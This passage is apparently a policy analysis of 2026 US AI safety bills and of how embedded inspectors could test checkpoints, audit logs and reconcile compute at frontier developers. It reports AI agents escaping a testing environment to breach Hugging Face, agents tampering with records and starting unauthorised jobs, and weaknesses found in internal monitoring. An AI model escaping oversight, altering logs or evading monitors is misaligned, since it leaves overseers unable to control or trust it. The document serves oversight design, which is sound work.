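| 45 days before release | Day 105 | Day 122 | Day 140 |
| When training ends, before internal use | Day 60 | Day 77 | Day 95 |
| At a checkpoint every 14 days | Day 14 at the latest | Day 31 | Day 49 |

The longer period in Warner's later bill helps most when tests are slow. If tests take 28 days, the authority would decide ten days before release under that bill, but two weeks after release under the July bill. Under either bill, the company could have been using the model internally for about two months or more before the decision, and the government would get no access to a model the company never sold.

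Requiring tests before internal deployment, as in the SAFE AI Act, would close most of that gap. A coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for the same thing in September, citing AI models that had escaped human oversight. But internal deployment is hard to define. Engineers constantly try out unfinished models, so requiring a government test before each trial would slow ordinary research. A rule that covered only company-wide use would let a small team run a dangerous model for months. Even a good definition could miss the company's own experiments. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face, for example, had escaped from a testing environment.

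The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start earlier still. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes monitoring at every stage of a system's life. Regular access to checkpoints would allow the earliest decision in the table but mean more work for the government and developers.

Definitions can narrow access considerably. The July text of Republican Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a company as a frontier developer once it has begun to train a frontier model. But every frontier model must also be a foundation model, which the bill defines as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A company could argue that a checkpoint nobody yet uses is not a foundation model. The government could answer that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risks from development and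 storage. The EU's AI Act has much the same problem, which an American drafter could avoid by explicitly covering models in training.

The July text also sets its duties by company size. It requires a safety framework from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It requires independent verification only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A well-funded laboratory that released no models and sold nothing would be exempt from both requirements, however dangerous its work. A drafter worried about internal deployment should therefore apply the law to companies that meet either the revenue or the spending threshold.

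### Government or private examiners

Government evaluators can draw on classified knowledge, don't depend on fees from the companies they evaluate, and can report findings directly to the officials who issue orders. But their capacity is limited. The EU's evaluation team is small, and the SAFE AI Act would need qualified people inside every covered company. Politicians who want a particular company to succeed or fail can also put pressure on government evaluators.

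The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations instead. Private groups can hire faster and pay more than the government can, and several of them could test the same company with different methods, but developers could choose the most lenient one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, in which the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

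Obernolte's FRONTIER text would use licensing to discourage lenient verification. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers after finding that they were independent of the industry and had adequate methods. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to control catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the failure and recommended adequate fixes that the developer then ignored. This would give verifiers a strong reason to record the problems they find. A verifier would also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

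Anthropic's draft takes a lighter approach. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would stop a company from paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator could still worry about whether the company would hire it again. An agency could remove most of that worry by assigning evaluators itself and charging companies a fee.

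Private examiners also add a step to the detection delay, since they must report to an agency before it can act. Anthropic's draft would give them 72 hours to report an imminent danger, starting when they complete their assessment. An examiner who saw something alarming in the first week of a two-month assessment could therefore wait until the end to report it. A better rule would start the 72 hours when the examiner first had good reason to suspect the danger.

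Drafters who prefer government testers still have to choose an agency. Warner's July bill and the American AI Security Act both favour the NSA, which knows a great deal about cyber attacks and keeping secrets. CAISI has more experience with frontier models. The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories, which have large computers and classified facilities. Warner's bill would have the NSA share its test facility with other federal agencies and open it to critical infrastructure operators and researchers, so people with different expertise could use one agency's access.

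### What a developer must open

Warner's July text would require a provider to supply access to its model's weights, configuration files, runtimes and the software libraries needed to run it. The NSA could then run the model on its own machines, study its internal activity and fine-tune it without the developer watching. But the bill doesn't require training data, internal logs or interviews with staff, so the NSA would not learn where the company was running the model or how much of the company's research the model was doing.

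The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also require developers to hand over a system's code, its training data and details of how they trained it. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA full access to models. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, treats the Act as part of a wider shift in federal AI policy towards national security.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, H.R. 10538 in the House, would compel the broadest access. Developers would have to give a new secretary of AI complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. That access could show all of a developer's computing use, which none of the provisions for access to models would do.

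Wider access gives a stronger basis for a decision, but moving weights to a government facility takes time and creates another copy that could be stolen. Examiners who work on the developer's own systems avoid the transfer and can start at once, but they have to trust those systems. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would be well placed to compare a model's test results with company records. They would still need an explicit right to those records, since working on site does not grant one.

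### What triggers an order

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced, would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the government could keep a model off the market without proving it was dangerous. If testing took longer than expected, the developer would have to delay the release, whereas under Warner's bills the release date would stay fixed and a slow examiner would run out of time. Needing approval would also give developers a good reason to submit their models early and answer questions quickly.

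An overcautious licensing agency could keep useful and harmless models from the public for months, and large companies would handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. A licence for release also would not cover internal use. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, likewise calls the administration's unpublished framework a de facto licensing system. A statute would at least make the rules public.

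The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three newest bills and has no binding federal safety standards. Under Obernolte's earlier text, the test was whether a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. That test would stop an agency from banning a valuable model over a remote danger. But nobody has a reliable probability for loss of control, while a developer could easily produce a large estimate of benefits to medicine or industry, so more impressive models would be harder to stop.

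The same text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The text is broader for incident reports, counting any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas California's law requires death or bodily injury. An authority would therefore learn of warning signs that might not justify an order on their own.

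Anthropic's draft uses similar numbers but also requires the risk to be imminent. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Politico report, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

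The word "imminent" would largely determine when the government could issue an order, and it protects companies from orders based on speculation. But before a loss of control, most of the available evidence concerns what a model could do and how it behaves in tests, and an examiner can rarely use it to show that a disaster is near. A model in the middle of training would almost never qualify for an order, and by the time its escape was imminent, an order might no longer help.

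A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach. A capability test lets officials act before anything has gone wrong, but read literally, it could cover any powerful model, including one whose developer had good safeguards. The SAFE AI Act uses more than one trigger, with safety standards and growth limits for ordinary cases and emergency orders for immediate danger.

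### Whether a court comes first

In their talks, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar considered letting the government block a model and leaving the company to challenge the decision in federal court. Anthropic's draft would instead require the Commerce Department to ask a judge to block a release (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). The company could argue its case in court under either design, but the designs differ in whether the model stays available in the meantime.

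Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved first. The export-control letter it received in June gave no specifics about the security concern, and a judge would have asked the department for its evidence. Prior review would also make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked.

But every day before the ruling adds to the detection delay. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours when the danger is clear, though they would take longer when the evidence was technical, classified and disputed, as evidence about a model's aims is likely to be. A bill could let the agency stop the model immediately for a short fixed period, after which the order would lapse unless a judge confirmed it. This would protect the company from a long shutdown without a hearing, and the public from a dangerous model running while the case was prepared.

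### The price of refusing

Under Warner's July text, a provider that failed to give the NSA access to a model would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was on the market without the security guidance the NSA issues after testing. The Attorney General would first have to notify the provider and allow it seven days to fix the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access.

A company could therefore release a model without letting anyone examine it, wait for the notice, withdraw the model within a week and pay nothing. The seven-day period is reasonable for honest mistakes about whether a model is covered, and a drafter could limit it to those. The fine also accumulates only while a model is available in commerce, so a company that refused access to a purely internal model would not owe it.

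Warner's minimum fine is also low. A company just big enough to need independent verification under Obernolte's FRONTIER text would have taken in $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. Warner's minimum would be about 2% of that daily revenue, and the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum of $1 million a day would be about 22%. Both percentages would be far smaller for the largest developers, which is an argument for tying fines to revenue, as the EU does.

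The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties but doesn't give an amount. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes prison sentences of up to 20 years, and Wilkins reports that individuals could also be banned from working in the industry for ten years. An executive cannot treat a prison term as a business expense, but engineers who feared prosecution might say as little as possible to evaluators, and a halt decision depends partly on their candour. Severe criminal penalties make the most sense for concealment and deliberate defiance, with fines for late or incomplete access.

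### Objections from the Senate, the White House and Anthropic

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed his voluntary accord with AI companies, and a Republican objection in the Senate blocked Warner's bill. The same day, Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) reported that the Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar negotiations had stalled. The negotiators had already disagreed over how far a bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Warner said he would keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

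Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to Warner's bill giving a board such broad authority. He had said he wanted to address catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. Under Warner's July text, a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop the tests for deciding which capabilities posed a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The board could interpret those terms broadly enough to cover a great many models. Its members could include experts who work for AI developers, subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

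However, that board could not have stopped a release. It would have designed evaluations and recommended good practice, and the NSA's testing would have led to voluntary guidance. Fixing the scope in the statute, on the other hand, can make it hard to update. Obernolte's FRONTIER text sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the regulator can raise but not lower. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less computation, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. Congress could address much of Cruz's concern by naming the dangers that justify access, including loss of control, and letting an expert body update the technical measures.

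The White House prefers companies to police themselves because it worries about stifling the technology's growth. Companies can adopt new safeguards faster than Congress can pass a law, and they lose business if their mistakes make customers lose trust. But a company would not bear all the harm from losing control of a model, so it may take more risk than the public would accept. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, notes that Trump's resistance to greater oversight put him at odds with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Even a Democratic Congress would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to enact a bill.

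Anthropic wants narrower legislation than most of the sponsors do. A spokesperson confirmed that the company had drafted its own bill and said it reflected policies Anthropic had advocated since June. The draft would override some state laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim also fears that passing a weak law now would prevent a stronger one later. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

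Hashim's concern about the legal position is plausible. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June without having to show that anyone would die. If the draft's casualty and damage thresholds became the only lawful grounds for blocking a model, officials would lose a power they have already used. Companies would gain the predictability they reasonably want after the June letter, but a published standard and prompt court review could provide it without such a high threshold.

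### The SAFE AI Act applied to the hypothetical case

If the SAFE AI Act were fully in force, evaluators would have to test the hypothetical model before the company used it internally. Suppose the company planned to start using it when training ended on day 60. If testing took ten days and the decision took seven more, the authority would decide on day 77. The Commerce Secretary could then block the release 73 days before its scheduled date. If internal use had to wait for the result, the company would not have used the finished model in the meantime.

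Stopping the training run itself would require more. Evaluators would already be on site, and regular checkpoint tests would allow a decision by day 31, well before training ended. But a dangerous score on a half-trained model might not amount to the serious and immediate danger that Jacobs gives as the ground for an emergency order. If the company had a growth limit and the model improved faster than it allowed, CAISI could enforce the limit without proving that a disaster was close.

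The outcome would be very different during the first 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law on the day the model crossed the threshold, the company could release the model on day 150, about 400 days before most of the new duties began. The Secretary would have emergency powers almost from the start, but would depend on voluntary testing, a whistleblower or an accident to learn of a need to use them. If the company offered the full 30-day window under the June executive order, officials could reach a decision on day 137 and issue an emergency order 13 days before release, but if it offered nothing, they might have no grounds to act.

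With capability doubling every four months, models would improve about 23-fold over those 18 months, or about 500-fold at twice that pace. Congress could reduce the risk by giving CAISI's existing staff a right to access checkpoints, logs and incident records from the day the law passed, while the department worked on its standards.

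## How continuous inspection inside a developer would work

Inspectors with a statutory right to continuous access would still need a procedure for using it. Private evaluators began developing parts of such a procedure in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI let them work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that they wanted to work there because tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development, and because many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

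### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six team members use company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that their access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified.

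METR's first large study from inside the company began before that announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

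Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR published its conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They cannot check whether the missing evidence supports the estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed.

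The study also produced a disagreement that would matter to an authority considering a halt. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published this view 113 days after 15 July, by which time the company could have trained a successor.

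METR could see the problem partly because it had read the private version of Anthropic's report. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. An official with only the public report would have had little reason to think the company was so close to doubling its research speed.

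METR had raised an earlier objection in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, in part because the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample (METR, 2026). Anthropic allowed METR to publish both criticisms, which is good evidence that an embedded evaluator can disagree with its host, but neither criticism obliged the company to do anything.

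### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would have employee-like access at OpenAI too. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. They cover Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

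| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or other evidence establishes it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | The first phase covers that run only |
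| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the largest announced team, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine training, evaluations and internal deployment. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports these terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

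Researchers have objected most to the rules on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

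The pilots are too new to have produced reports, and Transluce's six weeks do not begin until December. For now, they are evidence of what a company will accept. OpenAI has agreed to open checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems to outsiders in some form, so it cannot easily claim that such inspection is impossible.

### What a legal right would change

Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. A statute could let the agency choose its inspectors and allow the company to object only on stated grounds, such as a security risk or a conflict of interest. Access would continue as long as the company had a covered model. A company that refused a request would have to defend the refusal in court or pay a penalty, whereas now an evaluator can only complain in its report.

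Redaction would also work differently, because a statute could let the authority see material withheld from the public. Transluce must leave internal-only models out of its public report, though its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The results on internal models may be the most important for a halt decision. Inspectors should therefore send the authority an unredacted report, and the company could ask for redactions only in the published version.

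OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delaying publication is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but that is no reason to delay a confidential report to a regulator.

Government inspection would also change the legal risks for employees who answer questions. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal official about something material to an inquiry is a crime, while misleading a private evaluator usually is not. The threat of prosecution could make engineers more cautious when talking to inspectors. An agency could reduce this effect by keeping private evaluators alongside its own staff, so that employees had someone less intimidating to approach.

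### Registration and the test schedule

The procedure would start before training, when a developer registers a planned run. The registration would list the run's expected computation, the chips and sites it will use, the training methods, any earlier model it builds on, and the date when staff may first use the resulting model.

Drafters would have to decide which runs need an entry. If only very large runs needed one, a company could make a model much more capable through a series of short reinforcement learning runs that each stayed below the limit. But inspectors would be overwhelmed if every small experiment had its own entry. A reasonable compromise is to register large runs individually and report smaller ones as a monthly total for each project, with an immediate update when a project exceeds its estimate. Inspectors would suspect that a run had gone unreported if they found computing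 use that matched no entry, or a model in the access logs that came from no registered run.

Next, the inspectors and the developer would agree when to test. Tests every 14 days are easy to plan, but a company that doubled its chips partway through training would then do twice as much training between tests. The schedule could limit both the days and the computation between tests, and require an extra test before staff received wider access to a model. It should also cover models that have finished training. METR took this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined participating companies' most capable internal models at the time, regardless of release plans.

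Someone also has to choose which checkpoints to inspect. In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR can sample checkpoints and set its own priorities, but only within a single training run. Inspectors with legal powers could pick checkpoints at random from a complete list covering all runs, which would make it hard for a company to prepare one for inspection. This would sometimes interrupt engineers at bad times. Inspectors would have reason for concern if the list had gaps, or if scores jumped between two checkpoints by more than the declared training could explain.

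### Tests on the developer's machines

Inspectors would do best to test checkpoints on the developer's own computers, which is faster and safer than copying them to a government facility and gives inspectors the same tools that company staff use. But the developer controls those computers, so it could run a safer model than the one it claims to be running, or record the inspectors' questions and train the next checkpoint to answer them well.

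A digital fingerprint guards against the first trick. The fingerprint is a short code that the inspector's software computes from the file of weights, and changing any weight changes the code. The developer would submit the code when it saved the checkpoint, and inspectors would recompute it when they loaded the model for testing. They would also need to confirm that the answers came from that file, for example by rerunning a sample of questions on a machine they had set up themselves.

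Inspectors could protect their test questions by keeping some in reserve and using those only once. If a model did much better on familiar questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, they would know the test had leaked or the model had trained on something close to it. Transluce may use some of its own tools and evaluations at OpenAI, so it at least doesn't depend entirely on the company's tests.

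### Records and conversations

Between tests, inspectors would follow what models were doing inside the company. They could search the records themselves or ask the company for particular files. Requests protect more private material and take less of the inspectors' time, but an inspector can't request the record of an incident that nobody has mentioned. Direct search is therefore better for logs of agents' actions, access permissions and alerts from monitoring systems. Inspectors could be required to give a specific reason for reading employees' private messages.

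Even with complete access to incident records, inspectors would see only the incidents that the company's monitoring had caught. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, reported finding a number of new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system after attacking it for three weeks. A METR staff member had found several at Anthropic in a similar exercise published in March, according to METR's *Updates*. Inspectors should run such exercises regularly, by staging harmless misconduct and checking whether an alert reaches the log. They would also have reason to doubt the records if they first learned of an incident from a victim or a newspaper.

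Inspectors can use interviews to learn what the records mean and what they leave out. They should be able to speak to anyone alone, and employees should be able to approach them without telling the company. The developer might prefer an approved list of interviewees and a company lawyer in the room, to prevent careless disclosures and save engineers' time, but staff would then be unlikely to contradict their managers.

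OpenAI's attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since a stray remark from one engineer may be wrong. Inspectors could guard against that by treating the remark as a lead and looking for records that confirm it. If nobody at a company raises a concern for a year, the company may have no problems, or its staff may be afraid to talk. Interviews with people who recently left would help inspectors tell the difference.

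### Escalation and the preservation of evidence

Within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting a danger, an inspector should send a short warning to the authority that can order a halt, without waiting for the full analysis. The authority would then have seven days to order a halt, ask for a further test or explain in writing why it was doing neither. Warning this early would waste some effort on suspicions that came to nothing. A growing list of unanswered warnings would show that the system was failing.

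At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to executives and then to the board's safety committee. That might settle a dispute over documents, but the executives and committee members would also be weighing the cost of a delay to the company. A legal scheme would need to allow a final appeal to someone outside the company.

After an order, the developer would have to preserve the checkpoints, training data, code, logs and internal messages connected with the model. Deleting the weights would destroy the best evidence for an appeal and for learning what went wrong, but keeping them leaves a dangerous model in existence. One solution is to encrypt the weights and split the key between the company and the authority, so that neither could run the model alone.

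The authority would receive fingerprints of the logs every day so that it could detect later changes. This would guard against tampering by models as well as people, since OpenAI has reported that its agents have tried to tamper with records. METR argued in October that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure. Once an order was in force, the developer would urgently have to explain any hours missing from a log or any chips still drawing full power.

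### Reconciling runs with chips and electricity

None of these steps would reveal a training run that the developer had left off the register. Inspectors would look for unregistered runs by comparing the developer's account of its computing with outside records.

The hypothetical ledger below covers 30 days at a developer that declares 80,000 chips of its own and 20,000 rented ones. The figures are in millions of chip-hours.

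| Entry | Developer's account | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Available on its own sites | 57.6 | 57.6, from a count of serial numbers |
| Available on rented chips | 14.4 | 18.7, from cloud invoices |
| **Total available** | **72.0** | **76.3** |
| Registered training run | 30.0 | 30.0, from training logs and checkpoints |
| Experiments | 12.0 | No independent record |
| Service to customers | 17.0 | 17.0, from billing records |
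| Internal use | 5.0 | 5.0, from access logs |
| Idle or faulty, all on its own sites | 8.0 | 2.1, from electricity meters |
| **Total use** | **72.0** | |

The developer's own column balances, but the invoices show 26,000 rented chips instead of the declared 20,000, which adds 4.3 million chip-hours. If a busy chip uses 1.3 kilowatt-hours an hour, including its share of cooling, and an idle one uses 0.4, the declared activity on the company's own sites should have used about 67.7 gigawatt-hours. The meters show 73.0. The extra 5.3 gigawatt-hours would be enough for chips to have been busy during 5.9 million of the chip-hours declared idle.

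In total, about 10.2 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. On Nvidia H100 chips running at about 40% of peak speed, which is typical of large training runs, that would be enough for a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is still above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Each gap could have an innocent explanation. The company may have reserved cloud chips and never used them, or the invoice may cover different dates from the ledger. Hot weather would raise the electricity used for cooling. Engineers might have left failed jobs running, or recorded hours as idle when they were testing new hardware. More worrying possibilities include an unregistered run, continued training of a model after the authority had ordered the company to stop, and agents starting jobs without permission.

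An inspector would begin with the 6,000 extra rented chips and ask the cloud provider when they were active. If they had been running, their pattern of activity would help identify the work. Large training runs tend to draw heavy power for days and exchange a lot of data between chips, while the activity from running models for customers usually rises and falls with demand. A training run also has to save checkpoints, so the inspector would look for large undeclared files. A company could disguise some of these signs, but doing so would make its computing less efficient.

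Reconciliation would be imprecise even if no one falsified the records. A 1% error in the electricity readings could hide about 0.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP at the same speed. Inspectors could find a hidden frontier-scale run but might miss a smaller one that made an existing model more capable. They would also miss chips at a site they didn't know about, unless sales records or an employee led them to it.

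Researchers have proposed more exact methods. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit described chips that would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were processing. The developer would later supply a transcript of its training, and inspectors would rerun parts of the training to check whether they produced the same weights. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent layers, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. They warned that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested. An agency starting soon would therefore have to rely on counts, meters, invoices and people, which would leave some uncertainty.

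### What nuclear and bank inspectors have missed

Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants have done a similar job since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally keeps at least two at each site and reassigns them within seven years. Its rules give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees, and plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Specialists visit to inspect subjects the residents can't cover. The residents do not run the plant, and the agency issues any order to shut it down.

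That separation failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reported that inspections at the plant had produced inaccurate and incomplete information about its condition. The agency therefore had inspectors who did not fully understand the plant's condition and managers who were reluctant to shut it down.

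Bank examiners have broader powers. American law lets them examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The largest banks have had whole teams on site, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) rotates its team leaders every five years. Yet in 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by a unit in London. *The New York Times* reported that about 110 federal examiners worked inside the bank but none in that unit. A Senate subcommittee later found that the OCC had not noticed when the unit's regular reports stopped arriving.

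An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake by watching the flagship model while a small research team did something more dangerous. Having many inspectors won't prevent this if they look only where the company thinks the risk is. Inspectors need a list of the reports they expect, an alert when one is late, and some freedom to choose what else to examine.

Capture is harder to detect. It occurs when inspectors come to see things as the company does, or hope to gain something from it. In 2009 the Columbia professor David Beim reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found examiners too deferential to banks. One examiner told him that capture had set in within the first three weeks on the job. Supervisors had 31 open findings on Silicon Valley Bank when it failed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough.

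AI evaluators are especially exposed to capture because the field is small. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few people, lacks independence and depends on access that Anthropic can revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's public criticism of Anthropic is evidence that it is not captured. The objection that Anthropic can revoke its access is harder to answer without a law guaranteeing that access.

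Money can create similar problems. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but an inspector who might become rich through the goodwill of the company it inspects has a conflict of interest.

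OpenAI's protocols for assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. An agency could go further by barring inspectors from holding shares in AI developers or joining a company within, say, two years of inspecting it. It could rotate them every two or three years, sooner than nuclear inspectors, because so many AI inspectors have friends in the industry. Frequent rotation would lose knowledge of each company's systems, so the agency should replace only part of a team at a time. It should also have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. If newcomers kept finding serious problems that their predecessors had passed over, that would suggest capture or incompetence.

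### How many people five developers would need

The staffing estimate below assumes five developers, each with two large runs under way at any time. Examiners test a checkpoint from each run every 14 days, and each test takes 10 days. The developers supply computing power and office space.

| Work at one developer | Basis for the estimate | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Five testers for each of two runs | 10 |
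| Models' aims and internals | A team the size of Apollo's at OpenAI | 6 |
| Records of internal use and incidents | Daily review and tests of monitoring | 4 |
| Computing account | Monthly reconciliation and site visits | 3 |
| Interviews and reports from staff | Two interviewers, to corroborate each other | 2 |
| **Total** | | **25** |

Five such teams would need 125 people, or about 156 with a quarter more to cover leave, training and rotation. Another 60 people at headquarters would design tests, protect the agency's systems, handle legal work and prepare decisions, for a total of about 216. At $400,000 a person each year for pay and overheads, which is more than most government jobs cost, the staff would cost about $86 million a year.

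Staffing and cost depend heavily on how often examiners test. If they tested a checkpoint every 28 days, half the testers would be enough, which would save 31 people and about $12 million a year, but the worst-case detection delay would rise from 31 days to 45. Placing two resident inspectors at each company, as in the nuclear model, would require only ten people on site, but they could not test checkpoints from two runs and also follow everything else. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to study a single question at Anthropic.

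No institute could take on this work without growing or dropping other tasks. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, a sixth of the number required. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026, which would pay for about 25 people at the assumed cost per person, enough for one company's team. Britain's AISI comes closest, with a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but much of the budget pays for research.

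The money should not be hard to find. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A levy on developers to fund the whole inspectorate would average about $17 million each, or 1% of the annual revenue of a company just large enough to need independent verification under Obernolte's FRONTIER text.

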